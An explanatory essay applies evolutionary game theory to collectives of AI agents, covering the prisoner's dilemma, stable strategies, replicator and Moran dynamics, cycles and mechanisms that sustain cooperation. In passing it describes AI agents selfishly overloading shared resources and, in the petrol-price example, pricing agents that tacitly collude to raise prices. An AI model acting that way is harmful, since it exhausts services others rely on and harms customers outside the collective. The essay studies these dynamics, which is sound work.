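# Would evolution among AI agents settle at a balance between cooperation and self-interest?

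## The question and the ideas it rests on

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations whose members affect one another's success and in which more successful behaviours spread. Biologists began using it in the 1970s to explain how animals fight, but it also applies to AI agents, which are systems that choose actions over time. Most current agents are language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, with access to tools such as a web browser. A collective is a group of agents that influence one another without a central controller. *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter and colleagues, 2024) urges researchers to study "free-formed" collectives, the loosest kind, in which agents pick their own partners, topics and actions. If people or programs copy the agents that do well, the way agents treat one another can change without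 anyone deciding that it should. Their behaviour might settle at a lasting balance between cooperation and self-interest, lose one of the two, or keep cycling.

Suppose a website sells train tickets to many AI assistants but can answer only so many requests a minute. An assistant can hold back and send each request once, or it can grab by sending ten copies so that one gets through early. Grabbing gets its owner a ticket sooner, but the copies count towards the limit. When most assistants grab, duplicates use up most of the site's capacity, and nearly everyone waits longer than if all had held back. If owners notice whose assistant is quickest and adopt its settings, how many assistants will still hold back after a year?

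Researchers have described similar cases. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, imagine a team of agents that share a daily pool of credits for calling an outside program. Each agent spends freely because spending helps its own task. The credits run out well before the reset, and every task stalls, including those of the agents that spent little. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five agents share one server, and each requests between 2 and 8 teraflops of computing power per round. More power improves an agent's own work, but if the total passes a threshold, the server cuts every agent's share. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint will not solve such problems, because organisations with restrained agents soon lose out to organisations with unrestrained ones.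 This is a prediction about evolution that they support with argument rather than experiment.

### Variation, copying and differences in success

For a population to evolve, its members must differ, some kinds must survive better or multiply faster than others, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause this. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls the geneticist Richard Lewontin's version of these conditions perhaps the most commonly cited, and offers two new formulations. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, stressed how little the conditions require. Inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic. Resources need not be scarce, since two strains of bacteria with excess food still evolve if one divides faster. Lewontin wrote that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve".

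AI agents can differ in their underlying model, instructions, tools and memory. How they reproduce is less obvious, and papers place the copying at different levels. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a whole trained model as the organism. A model reproduces when a developer trains a successor from it, and it mutates when the developer changes the design or the training data. On this view, training a single model resembles the growth of one animal and does not count as evolution. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) places the copying among users. Its 512 simulated users run assistants and tend to imitate set-ups that earned more, and each inherited feature has a 0.25% chance of random replacement. This is cultural evolution, the spread of behaviour by imitation. AI agents can also pass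 on useful things they learn during their working lives to their successors, which mostly doesn't happen in biology. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian.

At any of these levels, a type's fitness is the rate at which others copy it, imitate it or keep it in use, relative to other types. Selection is the resulting change in each type's share of the population.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, deliberately built in all three ingredients. Twenty copies of one language model answered arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent reads before each task. Every answer earned money. In one market, agents paid a fine for each wrong answer, and in another they paid a small fee for each word-fragment of output. The experimenters replaced each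 bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt the language model wrote by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Under fines, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Under fees, agents wrote less and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Nothing in that market penalised accuracy, but the shorter answers that reduced an agent's fees also tended to be wrong.

No agent in the experiment knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds. The population still adapted, so selection does not require agents to have motives. The fall in accuracy suggests that cooperation could also spread or vanish as a side effect of selection for something else, such as speed. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed and copied agents at random. Over ten runs, accuracy drifted from 38% to 67%. This change was not distinguishable from chance, but it might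 reflect a tendency in how the model rewrites prompts. Experiments on cooperation need the same control, since a model that rewrites instructions might make them kinder or harsher even without selection.

### Prosocial and selfish acts

Biologists define social behaviour by its results because selection works on results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that an insect can be altruistic in this sense without consciously intending to help. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) sorts acts by their effects on the actor and the recipient. A selfish act benefits the actor and harms the recipient, and an altruistic act does the reverse. A mutually beneficial act helps both, and a spiteful act harms both.

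The same approach suits AI agents, whose motives, if they have any, are hard to establish. An agent behaves prosocially, or cooperates, when it accepts a loss or forgoes a gain and other members of its group benefit. It behaves selfishly, or defects, when it takes the larger gain for itself and leaves them worse off. These definitions don't depend on what the agent knows either. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied agents that repeatedly decide whether to try for a shared resource without knowing that its capacity is limited. Such an agent can crowd others out and have no way of finding out.

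West and colleagues measure a behaviour's effect on the actor over its whole lifetime, so they class a favour that the recipient later returns as a mutual benefit. Studies of AI agents more often record the payoff of each move, which makes the same favour prosocial when the agent does it, even if it is later returned. West and colleagues also exclude accidental benefits from cooperation. An elephant's dung feeds beetles, but the elephant is not cooperating with them. Likewise, an assistant that leaves the ticket site alone because its owner is asleep is not meaningfully holding back.

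"Prosocial" refers to the group, and what helps the group may hurt everyone else, so outsiders should not necessarily welcome a collective in which cooperation wins. Suppose several shops use agents to set prices, and each agent could win customers by undercutting the others. If each forgoes that gain and keeps its price high, the agents are cooperating by the definition above, and all the shops earn more because their customers pay more. Reid and colleagues cite evidence that this happens with simpler pricing software. After German petrol stations adopted it, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the programs had no explicit channel for communicating with one another.

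### Why defection wins a single round

The prisoner's dilemma reduces the conflict between private and common interest to two players and one choice. Each player cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. With the usual numbers, one player's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more in both cases, so a player who cares only about its own payoff will defect without needing to guess what the other will do. Two such players get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

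The argument also holds for a population whose players do no reasoning. Let *x* be the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population, where everyone meets partners at random. A cooperator earns 3*x* on average. A defector earns 5*x* from cooperators and 1 − *x* from other defectors, for a total of 1 + 4*x*. The defector's lead is therefore 1 + *x*, which is always positive. If higher payoffs mean more copies, the share of defectors grows at every step until no cooperators remain. The replicator equation expresses this comparison as a rate of change. The average payoff falls from 3 to 1 along the way, so selection can make a whole population steadily worse off even though the type that spreads is always the one earning more at the time.

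A service can be overloaded because its users fail to coordinate, even when they don't face a prisoner's dilemma. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave agents a choice between two servers, one with room for six jobs and one with room for two. Nine jobs remained. In all 24 runs in which agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 knew how the larger server could recover from a failure and saw proof that it had, all nine agents chose the larger server, so six jobs got done when eight could have. An agent that switched to the smaller server would have been certain to succeed, instead of having a six-in-nine chance. Switching would have helped both that agent and the group, but the agents all reacted alike, as a more selfless group also could.

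### Evolutionarily stable strategies

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals so often fight with restraint. In many snake species, for instance, rival males wrestle without using their fangs. The accepted explanation was that restraint benefits the species. Maynard Smith and Price showed that it can also benefit the individual. To test which behaviour would last, they introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. A strategy is an ESS if, when most of a population adopts it, no mutant strategy has higher fitness.

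Their exact definition has two parts. Write *E*(A, B) for the average payoff to strategy A against strategy B. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J,

- *E*(I, I) > *E*(J, I), or
- *E*(I, I) = *E*(J, I) and *E*(I, J) > *E*(J, J).

A rare mutant meets almost only the established type, so it dies out if it does worse in those meetings than the established type does. If it does equally well, its numbers may rise by chance until mutants start to meet each other. To resist them, the established type must then do better against a mutant than mutants do against each other. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, defection resists invasion by cooperators because a defector earns 1 against a defector, while a cooperator earns 0. Cooperation does not resist invasion by defectors, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 5 to their 3.

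Maynard Smith and Price tested the idea on five fighting strategies, simulating 2,000 contests for each possible pairing. Hawk always attacks dangerously. Mouse never does, and flees if attacked. Retaliator fights harmlessly until attacked, then strikes back. Hawk was not stable. Among Hawks, a Mouse averages 19.5 and a Hawk −19.5, because Hawks injure each other. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS because no other strategy does better against it, though they noted that Mouse does equally well. Retaliator narrowly fails to meet their exact definition, because neither it nor Mouse attacks first, so both average 29.0 against either strategy and neither does better than the other.

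Because of the tie, Mouse can become more common by chance. Once it passes 7% of the population, a fourth strategy, Prober-Retaliator, starts to spread. Prober-Retaliator attacks occasionally and keeps attacking if the opponent does not hit back. Unconditional cooperators can therefore live safely among conditional ones, but enough of them make exploitation advantageous again.

### Four meanings of balance

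A balance between cooperation and self-interest could be any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The balance could be a stable mixture, in which some agents always cooperate, others always defect, and their shares return to the same values after a small disturbance. This requires each type to do better when it is rare. Hawk and Mouse meet this condition. Against a Mouse, a Hawk earns 80.0 and another Mouse earns 29.0, but against a Hawk, as shown above, a Mouse does better than another Hawk. On these averages, the two types earn the same when about 57% of the population are Hawks. Hawks increase when their share is below that level and decrease when it is above. The mixture may not be stable if another type enters. Maynard Smith and Price's fifth strategy, Bully, attacks first but backs down from an opponent that keeps attacking. It would earn about 37 in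 this population, compared with about 24 for Hawks and Mice, so it would spread.

Or every agent could cooperate on some occasions and defect on others. Maynard Smith and Price found a case in contests without injury, where the animal willing to wait longer wins. No fixed waiting time is stable, because a slightly longer one beats it. A particular random spread of waiting times is stable, and they pointed out that it can arise either from individuals with different fixed habits or from individuals who vary their behaviour from contest to contest. The totals are the same in both cases, so an observer has to follow individual agents to tell which it is. Language models can easily vary their behaviour like this. When Ezaki and colleagues gave agents running GPT-6 Luna the same instructions and the same history of rejections, 58% tried the recovering server and the rest did not. The difference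 matters to anyone who wants to remove the selfish agents from a collective, because there is no separate group to remove if every agent is selfish now and then.

Another possibility is a conditional strategy, in which each agent cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, as Retaliator does. A population of such agents may look wholly unselfish until a defector appears, but its readiness to defect protects it. The strategy depends on information, because an assistant at the ticket site cannot treat grabbers differently if it cannot tell which assistants are grabbing.

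Finally, there may be no resting point, only a cycle in which cooperation and defection keep replacing each other. The average payoffs that Maynard Smith and Price published can produce such a cycle, given chance fluctuations and occasional mutants. In a population of Retaliators, Mouse can become more common by chance. Once Mouse passes 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator spreads at its expense. With few Mice left to exploit, Prober-Retaliator does worse than Retaliator, which takes over again, and Mouse can resume its drift. A single count during the cycle would show several types coexisting, much as in a stable mixture. Telling the two apart requires disturbing the shares, or waiting, to see whether they return to the same values. An experiment that stops after ten generations may be too short for that.

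## When selection leaves a mixture of cooperators and defectors

Whether a population settles, loses one type or keeps cycling depends on what each type earns from the others. For two types that meet in pairs, four payoffs determine the outcome. Two cooperators earn R each (the reward), and two defectors earn P each (the punishment). When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). In the prisoner's dilemma above, R is 3, S is 0, T is 5 and P is 1.

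### The replicator equation

Let *x* again be the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population. A cooperator earns R*x* + S(1 − *x*) on average, and a defector earns T*x* + P(1 − *x*). Under the replicator equation, the growth rate of a type's share equals its payoff minus the population average. With two types, this comes to

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) [(S − P)(1 − *x*) − (T − R)*x*]

The left side is the speed at which the share of cooperators changes. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is zero when either type is absent, because nobody can copy a type that doesn't exist. The square bracket is the cooperators' lead over the defectors, so its sign determines which way the share moves. In it, S − P is what an agent gains by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, and T − R is what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating too. The share stops changing when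 these two gains, weighted by how often each kind of partner turns up, are equal. That happens at the rest point

*x*\* = (S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R))

if this number lies between 0 and 1.

The equation also covers cultural evolution. Traulsen and Hauert explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) that it holds when individuals imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. If the owners of AI assistants instead switched to any set-up that earned more, however small the gain, the share of cooperators would change at a different speed, but with two types it would still move in the same direction and stop at the same point.

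### The four cases

The signs of the two gains sort all such games into four cases, leaving aside ties:

| | S less than P | S greater than P |
|---|---|---|
| **T greater than R** | Defection takes over | Stable mixture |
| **T less than R** | Bistable: the starting shares decide | Cooperation takes over |

The prisoner's dilemma belongs in the top left. Its values give S − P = −1 and T − R = 2, so the formula puts the rest point at *x* = −1, which is not a possible share. In any prisoner's dilemma the two gains have opposite signs, so the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, or no value at all. Cooperators decline even when they start with a large majority. Traulsen and Hauert solve the equation for a version in which cooperating always lowers the actor's payoff by the same amount. If that amount is 1, cooperators fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 9 units of time, and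 they keep their majority for half of that time.

Cooperation takes over when it gives an agent a higher payoff than defection whatever the partner does, for instance with R = 5, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0. Agents in such a game face no conflict between cooperation and self-interest. Biologists call this case by-product mutualism, according to EvoLudo's online tutorial *2×2 games*.

In the bistable case, the best choice is to do what most others do. Suppose a joint task pays well only if both partners work on it, with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. The rest point, where half the population cooperates, is unstable. With 60% cooperators, a cooperator earns 2.4 and a defector 2.2, so cooperation spreads. With 40%, a cooperator earns 1.6 and a defector 1.8, so cooperation disappears. Two collectives with the same rules can therefore end up with all cooperators in one and all defectors in the other,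 and an experiment that always starts from the same shares would find only one of these outcomes.

A mixture is stable only if T is greater than R and S is greater than P, which means each type does better when it is rare. For Maynard Smith and Price's Hawks and Mice, S − P is 39 and T − R is 51, so the formula gives 43% Mice and 57% Hawks, matching the earlier result.

### The snowdrift game

The usual example of a stable mixture involves two drivers stopped by a snowdrift on the same road. Either can get out and shovel, and both can drive on once the road is clear. Two AI agents that rely on the same broken tool would be in a similar position if either could spend time repairing it. In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, Doebeli and Hauert (2005) give both players a benefit *b* if at least one cooperates. A lone cooperator bears the whole cost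 *c*, and two cooperators split it equally.

With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2, two cooperators earn 3 each. A lone cooperator earns 2 while its partner earns 4, and two defectors earn nothing. So S − P = 2, T − R = 1, and the rest point is at a cooperator share of 2/3. At that point a cooperator earns 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 and a defector earns 4 × 2/3, which both equal 8/3, or about 2.67.

This population is stable, but it earns less than the 3 per agent that full cooperation would bring. The entire loss comes from the one pair in nine that consists of two defectors and earns nothing, since every other pair earns 6 in total. A higher cost lowers both the share of cooperators and the average payoff. Doebeli and Hauert's formula for the share of cooperators is 1 − *c*/(2*b* − *c*). If the cost rises to 3, the share falls to 40% and the average payoff to 1.6, against 2.5 under full cooperation.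 If the cost exceeds the benefit but is less than twice the benefit, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation disappears.

Suppose someone removes defectors from the collective until 90% of its members cooperate. At the original cost of 2, the remaining defectors earn 3.6 and the cooperators 2.9, so defection spreads until the share of cooperators is back at two thirds. The removal has a lasting effect only if it removes every defector and no new ones arrive. Halving the cost of cooperation to 1 would work better, because selection would then settle at 86% cooperators.

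Hauert (2004), in *Well-mixed populations*, points out that when each individual cooperates with a certain probability, that probability evolves towards the same rest points as the share of cooperators in a mixed population. A snowdrift population could therefore consist of agents that each cooperate two thirds of the time.

The ticket site involves many assistants at once rather than pairs, but similar comparisons apply. An assistant does better by grabbing when the others hold back, so a lasting mixture depends on how a restrained assistant does among grabbers. If the grabbers' duplicate requests push its single request to the back of the queue, restraint dies out. If the overloaded site temporarily blocks anyone who sends duplicates, the restrained assistant may do better than the grabbers, and some restraint would survive.

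### Small populations and the Moran process

The replicator equation describes an infinitely large population, in which luck averages out. Actual collectives may have only a few members. The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues had twenty. The Moran process is a standard model for such cases. Each step copies one individual picked at random, with fitter individuals more likely to be picked. The copy replaces an individual picked purely at random, so the population size stays the same. Traulsen and Hauert write fitness as 1 − *w* + *w*π, where π is the individual's payoff and *w* is the intensity of selection. At *w* = 0 only luck matters, and at *w* = 1 fitness equals payoff.

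Without mutation, this process always ends in fixation, the point at which one type makes up the whole population. A run of luck can eliminate either type from any mixture, and copying cannot bring it back. If seven cooperators and three defectors play the snowdrift game above at full intensity of selection, the chance that the next three steps eliminate all the defectors is about 1 in 380. Other routes to fixation are longer, but the population will reach it given enough steps.

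The time to fixation depends heavily on population size. Traulsen and Hauert's equations give an average of about 104 steps for these ten agents, or roughly ten replacements per agent. For 100 agents with 70 cooperators, the average is roughly 100,000 steps, or 1,000 replacements per agent. In games with a stable mixture, the average time grows exponentially with population size, so a large population will practically never reach fixation. The mixture is temporary in both populations, but in the larger one it could easily outlast the service that the agents use.

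The ten agents end up all cooperating in about 89% of cases, even though an infinite population with the same payoffs would settle at one-third defectors. An experimenter who saw the defectors vanish could wrongly conclude that selection had permanently eliminated selfishness. The experimenter can test this conclusion by adding a few defectors to the final population and seeing whether they spread.

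If new variants keep appearing, no state of the population is final. When they appear often, they restore any type that has died out, and the mixture forms again. When they are so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears, the population consists of a single type nearly all the time and occasionally switches. Over a long period, it could average two thirds cooperation and one third defection even though the two types were hardly ever present together.

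Luck can also help cooperators spread when they are too rare for selection to favor them. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues studied a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players repeat. One type of player always defects, and the other plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move. If pairs play ten rounds on average, with the usual payoffs, the game is bistable. In an infinite population, tit-for-tat spreads only if its share exceeds 1/17, or about 6%, so a single tit-for-tat mutant could not spread.

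In a finite population of *N* individuals, a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage takes over with probability 1/*N*, so selection favours any mutant with a higher probability of taking over. Nowak and colleagues proved that under weak selection in a large population, a single tit-for-tat player exceeds 1/*N* if the barrier is below one third. With these payoffs, that requires more than three rounds on average. In a population of four, it requires more than 6.75, because a player who helps its partner is helping a large share of its competitors. Very large populations are also unfavourable unless selection is weak, because stronger selection reliably removes tit-for-tat while it is rare.

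### Cycles between cooperation and defection

Once tit-for-tat has taken over, defectors cannot easily return. A defector gains in the first round, but its partner then defects too. Nowak and Sigmund (1988), in *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe two weaknesses of such a population. First, as with Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliators, unconditional cooperators can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. Second, if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, its partner retaliates in the next round, and the two go on taking turns to defect. Nowak and Sigmund described each strategy only by its probabilities of cooperating in the first round, after the partner cooperates, and after the partner defects. Even these simple strategies produced stable mixtures, several alternative end states, and cycles.

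Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, modeled three strategies in finite populations with mutation. The populations cycled from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to constant defection. Under some conditions, the population spent nearly all its time close to tit-for-tat, even though constant defection was the only strategy that did strictly better against itself than any rival did against it. A cycling population can therefore cooperate most of the time and still occasionally collapse into defection.

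Chance is not essential to the cycle. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed the same three strategies in an infinite population and compared three sets of assumptions:

- With no mutation and no extra cost for tit-for-tat, defectors almost always died out, leaving a mixture of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperators that depended on the starting shares.
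- When tit-for-tat paid a small cost for keeping track of its partner's moves, unconditional cooperators displaced it. Defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators make up about half the population, and in the end they took over completely.
- When the cost remained and mutation was added, stable cycles with substantial cooperation became possible. Mutation from any one strategy to any one other was enough.

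The cycles appeared only at certain combinations of cost and mutation rate. When tit-for-tat mutated into unconditional cooperation, nearby combinations led to a steady mixture of all three strategies, or defectors took over. Even where a cycle existed, a population of defectors stayed that way, so the outcome also depended on the starting shares. It is hard to use such a model to predict whether a particular collective would cycle, because nobody is likely to know its mutation rate or the cost of watching others precisely enough.

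Cycles can also arise without agents copying one another. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011), players learn from experience which of the three strategies to use. Cooperation and defection can keep alternating when players judge an opponent from only a small sample of moves. When players give less weight to the distant past, they can settle into cooperation. Both conditions could apply to AI agents with limited memory.

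Computer simulations that include more strategies show how cooperation usually breaks down. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that in populations of more than 500, over 80% of the transitions in these cycles are indirect invasions. A mutant that does no better or worse than the established strategy spreads by chance, which lets in a third strategy that could not have invaded before. The early stage is hard to detect because unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players behave identically until a defector arrives, so the number of cooperative acts stays the same while the population becomes more vulnerable to defectors.

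The option of staying out can produce a different kind of cycle. In a game that Traulsen and Hauert describe, group members can pay into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all participants, including those who paid nothing. Loners take a small fixed income instead of playing. Defectors do best when most agents contribute, and loners do best when most defect. As loners become common, the groups that still play become so small that each contributor gets back more than it paid, so contributing becomes worthwhile again. With strong selection and rare mutants, the population spends a quarter of its time with everyone contributing, a quarter with everyone defecting and half with everyone staying out. Without loners, it spends essentially all its time in defection.

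### Feedback from a shared resource

The payoffs so far have been fixed, but when agents share a resource, their behaviour changes what the next agent can gain. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) adds this effect to the replicator equation. When the resource is full, the payoffs are those of the usual prisoner's dilemma. When it is empty, R = 5, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0, so cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two sets. Cooperators restore the resource and defectors deplete it.

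The result is a loop in which cooperation spreads while the resource is depleted, and the cooperators gradually restore it. Defectors then do better than cooperators, so they take over and deplete the resource, which gives cooperators the advantage again. In the worked example, cooperators restore the resource twice as fast as defectors deplete it, so the resource holds steady only when a third of the population cooperates. A population that starts anywhere else cycles around this point forever, and a disturbance moves it to a larger or smaller loop.

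This exact repetition depends on the symmetry between the two sets of payoffs. Weitz and colleagues also worked out what happens without it. Write 1 after a payoff in the full state and 0 after a payoff in the empty state. If defection always pays in the full state and cooperation always pays in the empty one, the swings grow when

(P1 − S1) / (T1 − R1) > (S0 − P0) / (R0 − T0)

The left side compares the gain from defecting against a defector with the gain from defecting against a cooperator while the resource is full. The right side makes the same comparison for cooperating while the resource is empty. In one example, the two sides are 0.5 and 0.17, and the swings grow, with the population spending longer and longer near each extreme before it switches. In another, the sides are 0.33 and 0.63, and the swings die out, leaving a stable state in which a third of the population cooperates and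 the resource is about 40% full. How fast the resource changes relative to selection affects the path but not which outcome occurs.

Lasting depletion can be avoided only if cooperating with a defector yields a higher payoff than defecting too, as in the snowdrift game, when the resource is depleted. Otherwise, the population ends with defectors and an empty resource. Meeting this condition does not guarantee recovery. Some payoffs leave a mixture with too few cooperators to restore the resource, so the survival of cooperators does not show that the resource is safe.

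Many resources also recover without help from cooperators. Fish stocks regrow, and the shared pool of credits that Reid and colleagues imagined refills on a schedule. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) describes later models in which the resource renews itself, decays or passes a tipping point regardless of what the players do. Requejo and Camacho (2012) found that limited resources can alter the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma until neither unconditional cooperators nor defectors have an advantage. Through this feedback, the two coexist stably in a well-mixed population. The prisoner's dilemma therefore rules out a stable mixture only if its payoffs stay fixed.

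### Applying the models to AI agents

In the snowdrift game, defectors stop spreading at a third of the population, even though a defector among cooperators earns 4 to their 3. This contradicts the common argument that selfish agents will take over because they earn more than the cooperators they exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfishness spreads even though it harms the group, which contradicts the opposite common argument that this harm will make it die out.

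To learn which case applies to a real collective, researchers would have to measure how each type fares when it is rare. They could place one grabbing assistant among restrained ones, then do the reverse. Task scores alone would not be enough, because an assistant that gets more tickets may still become less common if owners choose assistants by price.

A model's result also depends on which strategies its builder includes. Hawks and Mice form a stable mixture until Bully enters, and cooperators who lose to defectors in a two-type model can return once tit-for-tat is available. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes three principles for choosing strategies. The first is that the list should be unbiased and its strategies computationally equivalent, which is hard to apply to language models because they can write strategies that nobody listed. Traulsen and Hauert distinguish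 processes that only copy existing strategies, such as the replicator equation, from those in which individuals may choose the best reply to the current population even if nobody is using it yet. An agent that reasons about its situation could choose such a reply, so defection could reappear after selection had removed it.

The mathematics therefore shows which payoffs allow a lasting balance, but we can't use it to work out the payoffs that actual AI agents face. Those payoffs also depend on more than the task, because reciprocity, reputation and the choice of partners can all change how much an agent gains by cooperating.

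## What can keep cooperation from being driven out

In a well-mixed population playing a prisoner's dilemma, cooperators disappear unless something changes the payoffs. They can survive if they help other cooperators more often than they help defectors. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes five mechanisms with this effect and gives a condition for each. The conditions apply to a simple prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives its partner a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself, and a defector does nothing.

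Suppose an AI agent can spend 1 unit of its computing budget on an answer that saves another agent 3 units, so that *c* = 1 and *b* = 3. Two cooperators earn 2 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so a mechanism has to make up that difference to keep cooperation from being driven out.

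| Mechanism | Cooperation can evolve if | Meaning of the symbols | With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b* | *r*: relatedness of the partners | *r* above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b* | *w*: chance of another round with the same partner | *w* above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b* | *q*: chance of knowing a partner's reputation | *q* above 1/3 |
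| Network reciprocity | *b*/*c* > *k* | *k*: average number of neighbours | Fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n*: largest group size; *m*: number of groups | *n* less than twice *m* |

### Relatedness

A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because relatives often carry the same gene. Two brothers share a given gene by descent with probability 1/2, and two cousins with probability 1/8. Nowak models this by supposing that each individual has a fraction *r* of its interactions with relatives of its own type and the rest with random members of the population. A cooperator then receives *rb* more help on average than a defector, and gives up *c* by helping. It does better than the defector if *rb* > *c*, which biologists call Hamilton's rule after W. D. Hamilton.

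With the example payoffs, cooperators score 0.5 more than defectors if all partners are brothers and 0.625 less if all are cousins. In both cases, the difference does not depend on how common cooperators are, so the population ends up with only one type.

Relatedness in this rule is a statistical quantity. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, writes it as *r* = Cov(*p*, *q*)/Var(*p*), where *p* is an individual's score for the genes behind the behaviour and *q* (unrelated to reputation here) is its partner's score. If everyone either always cooperates or always defects, *r* is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the chance that a defector's partner does. The formula has no term for ancestry, so it could also apply to copies of an AI model.

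### Repeated meetings

Direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation between unrelated individuals, but only if the same two are likely enough to meet again. If another round follows with probability *w*, a pair plays 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then earn an average of 2/(1 − *w*) each. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Defectors therefore cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players if 2/(1 − *w*) is greater than 3. This is true when *w* is above 1/3, so that pairs play more than 1.5 rounds on average.

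As in the earlier version of this game, defection is also stable, because a lone tit-for-tat player loses 1 to each defector it meets. Tit-for-tat spreads only if it starts with more than half the population when games average two rounds, or more than 1/18 when they average ten.

An accidental defection sets off retaliation between tit-for-tat players, and Nowak describes two remedies. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, or two thirds of the time in the example. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move did well and switches otherwise. Tit-for-tat is better than win-stay, lose-shift at starting cooperation among defectors but worse at maintaining it.

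### Reputation

Agents that rarely meet twice can still reciprocate if they know how a partner has treated others. In Nowak's model of indirect reciprocity, a cooperator knows its partner's reputation with probability *q* and helps unless it knows that the partner is a defector. Among cooperators, a defector earns 3(1 − *q*) and a cooperator earns 2, so the defector does worse if *q* is above 1/3. By the same calculation as for repeated meetings, cooperators must start as more than half the population to spread if agents know half of all reputations, but need only more than 1/18 if agents know nine in ten.

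The model assumes that everyone agrees who is a defector, but agents need some rule for judging a refusal to help. If every refusal damaged an agent's reputation, a cooperator who refused to help defectors would look like a defector. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) found that selection favoured a rule that avoids this problem. Under this rule, called stern-judging, an agent earns a good reputation by helping agents with good reputations and refusing to help those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite.

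When Nowak wrote, nobody had managed an exact analysis of the realistic case in which observers have different information and disagree about the same individual. AI agents could avoid some of that disagreement by consulting a shared public record, but the record would not help much if a defector could come back under a new name.

### Fixed neighbours

Unconditional cooperators can also survive if each deals with only a few neighbours, because they form clusters and mostly help one another. In the model behind Nowak's rule, a random individual dies at each step and is replaced by a copy of one of its neighbours, with fitter neighbours more likely to be copied.

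In a ring where each agent has two neighbours, a long row of cooperators can sit next to a long row of defectors. Each cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit of *b* = 3 and loses *c* = 1 each time it does so. The cooperator at the border helps two neighbours and receives help from one, so it earns 1, while the cooperator behind it earns 4. The defector at the border earns 3, and the defector behind it earns nothing. If the border cooperator dies, a cooperator earning 4 competes for its place with a defector earning 3. If the border defector dies, a cooperator earning 1 competes with a defector earning 0. The competing cooperator earns more in both cases, so cooperators tend to spread, even though the border defector earns more than the border cooperator. Both comparisons favour cooperators only if *b* is greater than 2*c*, which is Nowak's condition for *k* = 2 neighbours.

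The result depends on how copying works. If the process instead picks a successful individual first and replaces a random neighbour with its copy, the border defector is more likely to spread, because it earns 3 and the border cooperator earns 1. Cooperation then declines. Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, warn that some copying rules lead to very different results and that nobody had classified them all. The original rule would describe owners who replace a failed assistant by copying one of its neighbours, but not a company that pushes its successful assistant into other people's systems.

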